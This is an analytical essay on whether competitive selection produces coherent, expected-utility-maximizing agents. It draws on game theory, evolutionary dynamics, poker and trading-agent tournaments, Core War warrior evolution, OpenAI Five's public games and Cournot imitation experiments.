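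Bales offers some evidence that incoherent agents can survive competition. Company boards operate under heavy commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences are incoherent even though each member's are coherent. Firms keep majority voting anyway, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle much or because the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. The example is only suggestive, since Bales doesn't measure how often boards get into such cycles or how much they lose as a result.

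Greater intelligence may not make an agent as coherent as one would expect. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans violate them. One possible reason is that an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent. Omohundro expected AI systems to examine themselves and remove such inconsistencies, but Bales gives a reason a system might not. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

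Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that AI systems will be pushed toward approximating expected-utility maximizers, especially in situations that are common and carry a serious risk of exploitation. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a similar pressure. Rohin Shah and others had objected that coherence predicts nothing, because some utility function fits any behaviour. A player who always chooses rock might just enjoy playing rock. Grace answers that coherence depends on what the agent actually wants, which behaviour may not reveal. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple has a reason to change something.

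This pressure could lead an agent to reform itself, act through the design or selection process that produces agents, or give coherent agents an advantage over incoherent ones. Competition between agents is the last of these, but Grace concentrates on self-reform. She expects the other two to be similar but says she hasn't thought them through. She argues that the pressure has limits because humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, for example, people's choices between gambles violate independence. Grace notes that humans may be a poor guide to AI, since the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is for an agent to change.

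Selection can't replace a strategy with one that dominates it unless a dominating strategy exists and the selection process can find it. In rock-paper-scissors, none exists. Paper beats rock but doesn't dominate it, because paper does worse than rock against scissors. An equal mixture of the three doesn't dominate rock either, because it only ties on average against scissors, which rock always beats. A process that removed every dominated strategy would therefore leave all three in place. In larger games, a dominating strategy may exist but be hard to find, as the failed defences of KataGo suggest.

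### When a whole group is coherent

The money pumps so far involve one agent and one trader. Nau and McCardle's *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990) extends the idea to all the players in a game at once. In their setup, an outside observer knows the payoffs and makes side bets with the players. A player who chooses one strategy over another shows that they would accept a bet that pays what the chosen strategy earns minus what the other would have earned. For someone who plays rock instead of paper, this bet pays 2 if the opponent plays scissors and loses 1 otherwise. A rock player who expects scissors 60% of the time values the bet at 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so they would accept it.

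Nau and McCardle count a player as individually coherent if some belief about its opponents would make every bet implied by its choice worth accepting. Equivalently, its strategy is a best response to some belief. The belief need not be true, so the rock player counts as coherent. Their framework also doesn't assume that players can compare every pair of gambles, so the dispute over completeness affects it less.

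The observer can also combine bets with several players. An outcome of the game is jointly coherent if the observer cannot combine acceptable bets to win money at that outcome without risking a loss at any other. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

A correlated equilibrium can be described using an imaginary mediator who draws a combination of strategies at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which strategy to use. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying, given what it can infer from its own instruction about the others'. A traffic light works roughly like this. A driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic has red, and has no reason to stop. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which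 the mediator draws each player's strategy independently, so players can infer nothing about the others' instructions from their own.

Rock-paper-scissors passes this test. In its Nash equilibrium, each of the nine combinations of moves has a probability of 1/9, so all nine are jointly coherent, including the one in which paper beats rock. The rock player loses a point to its opponent, but the observer has no risk-free way to profit from the pair. The criterion applies to a single play of the game, so a player who lost a hundred separate rounds with rock would still pass it in each one.

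Other games contain cycles that the observer can exploit. Nau and McCardle take the following game from Bernheim. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The row player would choose Top if it expected Right, and Bottom if it expected Left. The column player would choose Left if it expected Top, and Right if it expected Bottom. Each of these four choices is coherent on its own, but each player must think it can outguess the other.

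The observer can profit from this by betting against every strategy except Middle and Centre. If the players choose Top and Left, the row player's bets cost it 5 for not choosing Middle and 7 for not choosing Bottom. The column player wins 2 + 7 = 9 from its bets, so the observer collects 12 and pays out 9. The observer gains 3 at each of the four corners of the table, and 1 if only one player chooses Middle or Centre. No money changes hands at Middle and Centre, which makes it the only jointly coherent outcome.

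A cycle of best replies doesn't always have this result, however. Another of Nau and McCardle's games has a cycle of six strategy combinations, and in each one player gets 10 and the other gets 5. If a mediator picks among the six with equal probability, the result is a correlated equilibrium that gives each player 7.5 on average, compared with 7 in the game's only Nash equilibrium. So, depending on the payoffs, players whose best replies form a cycle can still be jointly coherent.

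This result concerns what players could lose to an outside observer, while exploitability concerns what one player can lose to another. It also assumes that players accept side bets, which agents in a league have no way to do. The league's developers collect wins and losses, not the observer's profits. *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games*, which generalizes the theory to players who dislike risk, says the 1990 result is for risk-neutral players, who value a gamble at its average payoff.

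### Dominated strategies in a population that keeps cycling

A dominated strategy fails even Nau and McCardle's test for a single player. If another strategy always earns more, no belief about the opponents can make the dominated one a best response. Choosing it is therefore both a mistake in the game and a form of incoherence for a player who wants the game's payoffs. Cycles don't consist of dominated strategies, but they could help dominated strategies survive if the population kept changing before selection could remove them.

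To test this, add a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors, a copy of scissors that always earns e less than the original. In replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If x is a strategy's share, F its payoff and F̄ the population's average payoff, then

growth rate of x = F − F̄.

The ratio of copies to originals changes at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates:

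(F_scissors − e − F̄) − (F_scissors − F̄) = −e.

The average payoff and the effects of the rest of the population cancel out. After time t, the ratio of copies to originals is its starting value multiplied by exp(−et). With e = 0.1 and equal numbers at the start, there are about 37 copies for every 100 originals after 10 units of time, and fewer than 1 per 100 after 50. The copy dies out even if the population cycles between rock, paper and scissors forever.

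Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, show that convex monotonicity, a general property of selection dynamics, is sufficient and essentially necessary for eliminating strictly dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, confirm that the replicator result depends on how strategies spread.

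They call the weaker copy a feeble twin and add it to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's score more than a win raises it. In their numerical example, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −2. They study two rules for how players change strategy. Under the Smith dynamic, a player considers a strategy picked at random from the full list and switches with a probability proportional to how much higher its payoff is than the current strategy's. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic is similar, except that players compare the new strategy's payoff with the population's average.

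Under both rules, the population keeps cycling and the twin can survive. The table below gives the largest payoff gap e at which the twin keeps returning to a given share of the population.

| Share that the twin keeps reaching | Largest gap under BNN | Largest gap under Smith |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| At least 5% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| At least 1% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The gaps in the Smith column are large for a game whose best payoff is 1, because paper players can gain by switching to either scissors or its twin. When nearly everyone plays paper, paper earns about 0, scissors earns about 1, and a twin with a gap of 0.31 earns about 0.69. Players consider scissors and the twin equally often and switch in proportion to the gain, so about 41% of those who first leave paper switch to the twin. Some of them later notice that the original scissors earns more, but the difference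 is small, so they switch slowly. Before they have all switched, rock becomes the best choice, and players leave scissors and its twin together. The next time paper becomes common, more players take up the twin.

Replicator dynamics can also describe players who compare payoffs, but these players only consider the strategy of someone they happen to meet. If twins are rare, almost nobody considers becoming one. Under the Smith dynamic, players consider rare strategies as often as common ones. So if AI systems spread through customers' choices, customers who try products from the whole market could keep an inferior system in use, whereas customers who copy one another might eliminate it.

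The twin's survival under these rules depends on the cycling. If the population settled down, payoffs would stop changing and everyone using the twin would eventually switch to something better. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that any resting point must be a Nash equilibrium, which contains no strictly dominated strategy. The population doesn't settle because a loss subtracts more than a win adds. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the two amounts are equal, the same two rules lead the population to equilibrium, and the twin disappears. This example therefore gives no reason to expect dominated strategies to survive in a zero-sum league, but competition outside games need not be zero-sum.

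Hofbauer and Sandholm's main theorem covers many more rules. It applies to any rule under which small changes in payoffs or shares have only small effects, growth goes together with higher payoffs overall, the population rests only at a Nash equilibrium, and an unused strategy starts to spread when it becomes the best reply. For any such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. Their proof uses a specially constructed game, so it doesn't show how common such games are. But even in a simple game, a small change to the replicator rule can overturn its result. In a version where a loss scores −1.1, they combined nine parts replicator dynamics with one part Smith, and the feeble twin survived.

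Copying other players doesn't guarantee that dominated strategies are eliminated either, as *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows. In the standard models of imitation, a player meets one other person at random and decides whether to copy them. Mertikopoulos and Viossat let players sometimes meet several people before choosing whom to copy, which can favour rare strategies. Suppose 10% of a population plays the twin and 90% plays scissors. Someone who meets one person considers the twin 10% of the time. Someone who meets three people and picks at random from the distinct strategies they use considers it 13.6% of the time. This advantage can make up for a slightly lower payoff. A bias toward common strategies can also protect a dominated strategy once it is widespread.

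If players copy successful players without comparing those players' payoffs with their own, a dominated strategy can survive without a cycle. If two strategies are identical and the rarer one has an advantage, the population moves toward an even split. Making one of them slightly worse shifts the resting point a little but doesn't eliminate the worse strategy. For a dominated strategy to survive when players do compare payoffs, Mertikopoulos and Viossat need either a population that keeps cycling, as Hofbauer and Sandholm did, or an environment that fluctuates for outside reasons.

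The twin dies out if players always switch to the best available strategy, because they never adopt it. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that anyone who notices that a strategy is dominated should stop using it. But they doubt that players in large, complicated games can always notice, because they may not know what every strategy would earn in every situation. A capable AI system might be better at noticing than the players in these models. The twin also survives only when its disadvantage is small enough. An agent that loses a little to a money pump once a year might persist like a feeble twin, but one that loses money on every trade would have a much larger disadvantage.

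## When competition rewards generalists and when specialists

When no strategy dominates all the others, the winner depends on how the organizers add up the results and on who else takes part. This is true even when the strategies don't beat one another in a cycle.

### Three players and two scoring rules

Suppose a robust player E, a specialist S and a weak player W meet in a zero-sum game. E beats each of the others by 1 point, and S beats W by 10. Each row below shows one player's results.

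| | Against E | Against S | Against W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| S | −1 | 0 | +10 | 9 |
| W | −1 | −10 | 0 | −11 |

If the prize goes to the highest total, S wins easily. Suppose the players play the same way, but the organizers repeatedly remove the player with the lowest total and add up the results again among those who remain. W goes out first, leaving only the match between E and S, which E wins by 1 point.

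Among these three strategies, E has an exploitability of 0, S of 1 and W of 10. S wins more in total than E despite being more exploitable, even though E beats everyone and the game contains no strategy cycle. Arguments that competition rewards specialists usually rely on cycles, but specialists can also win by taking more from weak players than anyone else does.

In a two-player zero-sum game, elimination never removes a player who beats every other player. The remaining players' totals add up to zero, and this player's total is positive, so someone else's must be lower. If the strongest players form a cycle, no such player exists, and the winner depends on the margins. Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 1. A has the highest total, but B has the lowest and goes out first, and then C beats A in the final.

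### Computer poker under both rules

The Annual Computer Poker Competition used both methods of choosing a winner in each of its three games, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of a competing team. Under the total bankroll rule, the program with the highest total winnings comes first, as Carnegie Mellon University explains. Under the instant runoff rule, the program with the lowest total drops out in each round.

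The table shows the winners in 2010 and the winners of the two-player no-limit game in 2016 and 2017. The 2010 list comes from the Computer Poker Research Group (2010), which entered the program Hyperborean. Only limit games fix the size of bets.

| Game | First on total winnings | First in the runoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, two-player limit | PULPO | Rockhopper |
| 2010, two-player no-limit | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean |
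| 2010, three-player limit | Hyperborean | Hyperborean |
| 2016, two-player no-limit | Baby Tartanian8 | Baby Tartanian8 |
| 2017, two-player no-limit | Intermission | Intermission |

The two rules produced different winners in two of these five contests. In the 2010 limit game, PULPO won on total winnings, Rockhopper won the runoff, and neither reached the top three under the other rule. In the no-limit game, Tartanian4 and Hyperborean each won under one rule and came third under the other. But several teams entered separately labelled versions for the two rules, so some of the difference may come from how they prepared.

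The 2016 runoff shows how much can depend on a few close matches at the end. Carnegie Mellon University first reported that Baby Tartanian8, which its researchers had built, had come third. Waugh (2016) then announced in *ACPC 2016* that the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards, which in effect gave the organizers a sample of two. After they reran the matches, Baby Tartanian8 came first.

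In 2017, Intermission won under both rules, but PokerBot5 came second on total winnings and fifth in the runoff. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) gives scores in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. On total winnings, Intermission averaged 329.7 and PokerBot5 averaged 327.1, so close that Waugh had only about 65% confidence in their order. PokerBot5 lost an average of 209 per hand to the four programs that finished above it in the runoff, so its high total came from beating the programs that finished below it.

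PokerBot5 lost that much to four opponents but still averaged 327 per hand against all twelve, so it must have won roughly 600 per hand from the other eight. This assumes that teams with two versions played about equally well with both. For comparison, a player who folded every hand would lose 750 per hand. PokerBot5 survived the runoff while there were weak programs to beat and was eliminated when only strong ones were left.

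### Markets that weak players keep joining

A tournament has a fixed list of entrants, whereas a market's participants change. To see how the mix matters, suppose that each player meets opponents drawn at random from a large population, and let e, s and w be the shares of E, S and W. Players tie with copies of themselves, so the average payoffs are

E: s + w

S: 10w − e

and the gap between them is

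S − E = 10w − e − s − w.

The three shares add up to 1, so e + s = 1 − w, and the gap is 10w − 1. S therefore earns more than E whenever weak players make up more than 10% of the population, however the rest are split between E and S. If 20% of players are weak, S earns 1 point more per game than E.

A coherent agent that wanted only to win points, and knew that 20% of its opponents were weak, would choose S, accepting the small loss to E for the large gain from W. So an exploitable specialist thriving in a market doesn't show that competition there tolerates incoherence. The specialist may be playing the strategy that an expected-utility maximizer would choose against the same opponents.

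What happens next depends on whether more weak players arrive. In replicator dynamics without newcomers, W always earns less than average, so its share keeps falling. S gains on E until weak players drop to 10% of the population, then loses ground. E eventually takes over, as it does in the runoff.

Now suppose that newcomers, all of them weak, replace a randomly chosen fraction m of the population per unit of time. The share of weak players stays constant when arrivals match losses:

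m(1 − w) = w(e + 10s).

Robust players (E) and specialists (S) can coexist only if they earn the same, which requires weak players to make up 10% of the population. Substituting w = 0.1 and e = 0.9 − s into the equation gives s = m − 0.1. With m = 0.4, the population settles at 10% weak players, 30% specialists and 60% robust players. Specialists die out if m is below 0.1, and robust players die out if m is above 1.

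In this model, an open market can support specialists indefinitely. Weak players stay at 10% over a wide range of arrival rates, because a faster inflow mainly increases the number of specialists. Someone who looked only at the small share of weak players might wrongly conclude that they hardly mattered.

The assumption most likely to fail is that weak players keep coming no matter what happened to earlier ones. If people hear about the losses and stay away, m falls and the specialists disappear. Newcomers may also learn, and their speed of learning matters for the same reason. In pricing experiments, some language-model sellers profit from rivals that learn slowly.

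### A trader that let others find the price

A Santa Fe Institute tournament shows a related dependence among trading programs. It used a double auction, in which buyers announce what they would pay and sellers announce what they would accept. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reports that 30 programs took part and that the organizers paid prizes in proportion to trading profits. This is the total-winnings rule again, but the game isn't zero-sum because a trade can benefit both sides. If a buyer values something at 100 and it costs the seller 60, any price between the two gives them a joint gain of 40.

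The winner, a program by Todd Kaplan, mostly waited while the other traders negotiated. When the best bid and the best asking price were close together, it took the deal. The runner-up worked in much the same way.

Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) report that in their trading tournament, a varied mix of programs typically brought prices to the level where supply met demand and achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade. Rust, Miller and Palmer report in *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies* that a simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed programs that made statistical forecasts, used explicit optimizing principles or relied on sophisticated learning.

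This counts against a crude form of the maximizer lesson, that an agent explicitly calculating its best action should beat one following a simple rule. But it doesn't show that coherent agents lose, because a program can optimize perfectly for a market unlike the one it is in. Someone who wanted only profit and knew that most rivals would do the negotiating might well have chosen to wait.

Rust, Miller and Palmer then let more profitable strategies become more numerous. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, Kaplan's program outperformed the others when the types were about equally common, but its advantage did not last. Once its copies were in the majority, the market became less efficient and the population fluctuated. Kaplan's program relies on other traders to reveal what the goods are worth. If the buyer and the seller in the earlier example both wait for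 someone else to act, they may miss the trade and lose the gain of 40.

The program did well across many trading environments, but it depended on having enough traders of other kinds around it. A tournament that varied only supply and demand would have shown its success across environments without revealing that dependence.

*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes later tests by Tesauro and Das in which two newer algorithms, GD and ZIP, outperformed Kaplan's. GD estimates how likely the market is to accept each price and picks the one with the highest expected profit. ZIP raises or lowers its profit margin depending on which offers other traders accept.

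The same report covers work by Walsh and colleagues, who applied replicator dynamics to a market with three trading programs: GD, ZIP and Kaplan's. They found several resting points, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. When they shifted a small part of the other two strategies' payoffs to GD, GD came to dominate from most starting mixes. In such a market, a modest improvement to one program could change which kind of trader prevails.

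### Changing the mix and the clock

For years, researchers ranked trading algorithms by testing two at a time against each other, often with half the traders using each. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (Rollins and Cliff, 2020) describes the accepted ranking, which was, from best to worst, Adaptive Aggressive (AA), GDX, ZIP and ZIC. ZIC, the simplest of the four, quotes random prices but never trades at a loss.

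The ranking depended on how many traders used each algorithm. According to Rollins and Cliff, Vach (2015) found AA ahead at some ratios and GDX ahead at others. Cliff then ran over 3.4 million simulated market sessions with a wide range of mixes. ZIP earned more than AA in some mixes, and SHVR, a very simple strategy that came with the simulator, earned more than AA in others.

*Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) gives an example similar to E, S and W. A single ZIP trader does exceedingly well among ZIC traders but less well in a market full of GDX traders. To eliminate this effect, the study tested every possible ratio of traders and averaged the results. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms when nobody knows the mix, but it gives every ratio equal weight. A real market has only one mix at a time, so the best algorithm on average may not be the one that gains share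 there.

In the original simulator, the market paused while a trader calculated, however long that took. Rollins and Cliff then built a version in which the traders ran in parallel, so a faster trader could take a deal while a slower one was still calculating. The ranking became ZIP, AA, ZIC, GDX.

GDX comes from a family of algorithms that explicitly maximize expected profit, yet it finished below a trader that picks prices at random. Its calculations may have been good, but they arrived too late. The experiment shows that a ranking obtained by ignoring computation time can fail when that time matters, as it does for most real competitors. Faster code or hardware might restore GDX's position, so the result doesn't show that calculating expected profit is a bad idea.

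### Evolving programs for Core War

In the poker and trading contests, people wrote most of the strategies and the organizers then compared them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of training opponents determines whether training produces specialists or generalists. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a shared block of computer memory. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. It can do this by overwriting their instructions, copying itself around the memory or scanning for enemies before it attacks.

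A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the first warriors and proposed changes to them. An evolutionary algorithm kept the versions that did best, along with others that behaved differently and might lead to better warriors later. Warriors still running shared a fixed number of points over time, so a warrior gained by surviving and by eliminating others.

In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues took 294 warriors written by people and evolved a new warrior separately against each. Of the 294 human warriors, 283 (96.3%) lost to or tied at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors.

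The two figures apply to different situations. An owner who knows which opponent is coming and can pick the right warrior for it needs only a good collection. An owner who must commit to one warrior in advance faces something closer to the 28%. Either situation could arise in a market for AI systems, depending on whether customers choose a system for each task or use the same one for everything.

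The collective figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because only one of the 294 evolved warriors has to beat or tie each human one. If each had an independent 28% chance of doing so, at least one would almost certainly succeed against any given opponent. The low individual figure is better evidence that training against one opponent produces a narrow warrior.

In each round of the second experiment, a new warrior evolved to defeat earlier champions. Kumar and colleagues started 96 separate runs from different human warriors and varied how many past champions the new one had to face. They tested the evolved warriors against 317 human warriors not used in training. The share that an evolved warrior could beat or tie rose over the rounds. One of the better warriors, which the researchers chose as an example, beat or tied 84.5%.

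Training new warriors against up to ten past champions, instead of only the latest, also reduced the number of three-way strategy cycles among champions by 77%. This agrees with the experience of AlphaStar's developers, whose game has very different moves.

More surprisingly, average generality rose even when a new warrior faced only the latest champion. That kind of training produces no overall improvement in rock-paper-scissors, but in Core War some warriors are better than others against most opponents, so it can still find improvements. Each round of evolution also started from all the earlier champions, which may have helped to preserve their abilities. Strategy cycles and improvement can therefore occur in the same population, so a developer who finds cycles shouldn't assume that improvement has stopped.

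Independent runs also became more alike in how their warriors performed against the human ones, although not in the text of their code. Kumar and colleagues caution that this convergence is weak, appears only when they combine many runs, and on their fitted curve would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Some slowing within a single run is also expected, because each new champion makes up a smaller part of the opposition than the last. The convergence is therefore only limited evidence that competition pushes different agents toward one general design, which would support the maximizer lesson.

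Even if the warriors converged completely in what they do to opponents, that wouldn't show whether they have coherent preferences, or any preferences at all.

The old champions also never adapted. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of its own project, suggests that future work could let many agents evolve at once, which would better resemble large real-world populations. A new warrior would then face opponents that were learning to beat it.

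### OpenAI Five meets the public

Training opponents also limit what a developer can learn about an agent. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. It trained in games where copies of itself played every character. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

Later that month, OpenAI let anyone play against its new system for four days. The company already knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-on-one program, but said it did not know how exploitable the new system was.

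Before the event, Irpan (2019) expected somebody to find a weakness. He thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill, as it had when visitors to a Dota tournament used odd strategies to beat the one-on-one program after it had defeated professionals. He also quoted OG's captain, N0tail, who was sure that his team would win at least one of five more games and start winning more over ten.

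OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), which counts 30,937 human players across all modes. The bot's win rate was 99.4%. Packt Hub points out that humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but without those the rate is still 99.0%.

One team won ten games, almost a quarter of the human total. ONE Esports reports that it won them in a row, each time by split-pushing, which means attacking in several parts of the map at once instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. If every team had the same 1% chance in each game, ten straight wins would be practically impossible. The team had almost certainly found something that worked against this opponent in particular.

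Irpan was right that someone would. The evidence on whether the number of players or their skill mattered more is more mixed, since the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and GamesBeat says it took 459 games to get the first human win. Most people who tried probably had little chance to test an unusual plan properly, because they lost too quickly or gave up.

DeepMind had used exploiters in AlphaStar's league to look for such weaknesses during training. OpenAI Five's copies could in principle have discovered split-pushing too, but a copy that played in the usual way would give the system little practice against a team that kept doing it. OpenAI Five beat the world champions without revealing the problem, though they played only two games.

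The ten losses barely affect OpenAI Five's win rate against the public, so a selection rule based on that rate would keep the system and might never give its developers a reason to fix the weakness. The weakness would matter more in a market where the successful team could return as often as it liked, raise the stakes each time, or sell its method to others. OpenAI's event ended after four days, too soon to show how many other teams would learn to exploit the weakness.

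## Beating a rival and earning more outside zero-sum games

OpenAI Five could only win a match if the other team lost. In a game like that, an agent never has to choose between beating its rival and doing well for itself. Firms often have to choose, and whether selection favors beating a rival or doing well for oneself depends on which agents the selection rule compares.

An agent's relative payoff is its payoff minus that of its rivals. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that earns u leaves its rival with −u, so its relative payoff is u − (−u) = 2u. Doubling payoffs doesn't change their order, so the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent also beats that opponent by the most. In other games, the strategy that earns the most may not be the one that wins by the most.

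### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and each decide how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output. The table shows the row firm's profit, then its rival's.

| | Rival produces 3 | Rival produces 4 | Rival produces 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm produces 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 | 9, 18 |
| Firm produces 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 | 8, 12 |
| Firm produces 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

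If both firms produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, because a firm that produces q against a rival's 4 earns q(8 − q), which is highest at q = 4. This is a Nash equilibrium. If one firm raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2, and that firm earns 12 while its rival earns 8. It earns 4 less than before, but 4 more than its rival. No other output would give it a larger lead, since its lead is (q − 4)(8 − q), which is highest at q = 6.

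Suppose an investor looks only at this market, closes the less profitable firm and replaces it with a copy of the other. The firm that produces 6 survives, so soon both firms produce 6 and earn nothing. Either could earn 9 by cutting its output to 3, but its rival would then earn 18, so the investor would close the firm that cut its output.

The outcome changes if the investor also owns a second market, where both firms still produce 4, and compares all four firms. The firm that produces 6 still earns 12, but the other three average (8 + 16 + 16)/3 ≈ 13.3, and that average approaches 16 as more markets are added. Producing 6 doesn't earn more once it becomes common, either. Against a rival that produces 6, a firm earns 0 by producing 6 and 8 by producing 4, so if those are the only options, 6 is a dominated strategy. Selection within a single market can therefore favour a dominated strategy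 without any cycling, whereas the feeble twin in Hofbauer and Sandholm's model needed a population that never settled.

A league that ranked firms by who finished ahead would have the same effect as the investor with one market. One firm's lead is the other's deficit, so scoring by leads turns the market into a zero-sum game. Producing 6 has an exploitability of 0 in that game, because a rival that produces any other amount q falls behind by (6 − q)² as long as the price is above zero. The league would produce unbeatable agents that made no money when they played each other.

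### Selection and profit maximizers

Milton Friedman conjectured that profit maximization sums up what firms need to do to survive. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this isn't generally true when firms have market power, meaning that a single firm can affect the price. A firm may give up some profit, and with it some chance of survival, in a way that hurts its profit-maximizing competitors more. Schaffer calls this spiteful behaviour. In the example above, if the chance of survival rises with profit, the firm that moves to 6 becomes less likely to survive than before, but more likely than its rival.

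This can happen without anyone intending harm. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, reached a similar result for firms that merely imitate. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, explain how it works. In each period, every firm copies the output that earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally a firm tries a random output. When the price is above the cost of producing another unit, the largest producer earns the most, so the others copy it. When the price is below that cost, they copy the smallest producer, which does best. If all firms have the same costs, the market therefore spends almost all its time in the long run at the output where price equals the cost of another unit. In the two-firm market, that is 6 units each.

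Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the result to a wider class of games. This class includes the use of common resources, such as fisheries, and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize.

Apesteguia and colleagues found that the theory can fail if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs. That firm can move a little way from the competitive output and still be the most profitable. The others copy its output without realizing that its higher profit comes from its lower costs. If firms can choose among finely spaced outputs, a series of these small moves can take the market to any output level shared by all the firms.

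They then tested this on 45 students, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students didn't know how the game calculated their profits, but after each round they saw what everyone in their group had chosen and earned. Producing 20 units each would have maximized the group's profit, the Nash equilibrium was 30 each, and at 40 each the price fell to zero. Groups with equal costs produced an average of 34.1 units per player, and groups in which one player received a bonus, equivalent to lower fixed costs, produced 34.7. Profits were about 40% below the Nash level in both kinds of group. The most common choice was 40, which was also the highest output allowed, so some students may have chosen it just because it was the maximum.

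Sixty rounds may also be too few to show where such a market ends up. *From Imitation to Collusion* reports a similar experiment lasting 1,200 periods. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 periods, but began to fall after 100 and eventually dropped below the Nash equilibrium to effectively collusive levels. People can apparently learn that imitating the winner makes everyone poorer. A selection process that closes the less profitable firm each period gives them no time to learn this.

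*Imitation in Cournot oligopolies with multiple markets* (Hedlund, 2015) models firms that imitate both their rivals and firms in other markets. The outcome lies between the Nash equilibrium and perfect competition, and becomes less competitive as the number of markets grows. This fits the example of the investor, who stops rewarding the firm that produces 6 once there are other markets to compare it with.

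These results undermine the claim that selection leads to profit maximizers, but not necessarily the claim that it leads to coherent agents. A firm that wants to be as far ahead of its rival as possible can have a consistent utility function, and it would produce 6. A firm that copies the last winner without wanting anything also ends up producing 6. Selection on relative payoff favours both, so we can't tell from the survivors' behaviour whether they are maximizing anything. Even if they are, they may not be maximizing what their owners want. Someone who buys whichever of two trading systems finished ahead in the same market may be choosing the one that did more damage to the other.

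### Winning every match and dying out

The prisoner's dilemma creates the same conflict between beating a rival and earning more points. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual scoring, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for it.

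In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies for the repeated game. Such a strategy cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players did in the previous round. Its probabilities tie the two players' scores together so that, over a long match, the extorter's average gain above 1 point per round is a fixed multiple of its opponent's. For a multiple of 3, an extorter can use these probabilities:

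| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against an opponent that always cooperates, this extorter averages about 3.73 points per round, while its opponent averages 1.91. No opponent can outscore it in the long run.

However, when two extorters meet, both eventually defect and neither ever cooperates again, so each averages 1. Extorters also average 1 against tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. This is because tit for tat scores about the same as any opponent over a long match, and an extorter can only tie with its opponent if both average 1. In a large population with only these two strategies, the extorters die out even though they never lose a match, because they average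 1 against everyone, while tit-for-tat players average 1 against extorters and 3 against each other.

Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found in 2013 that extortionate strategies are not evolutionarily stable in general and give way to less coercive ones. How far they decline depends on the other strategies in the population. If the others always cooperate, extorters can persist, but with the probabilities above, their share settles at four ninths because beyond that they meet each other too often.

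### Which language models multiplied

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that included language models as players. Six of them began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google Gemini model and an OpenAI model. Each agent played all the others, and every match had a fixed probability of ending after each round. The models were told this probability and prompted to maximize their total score.

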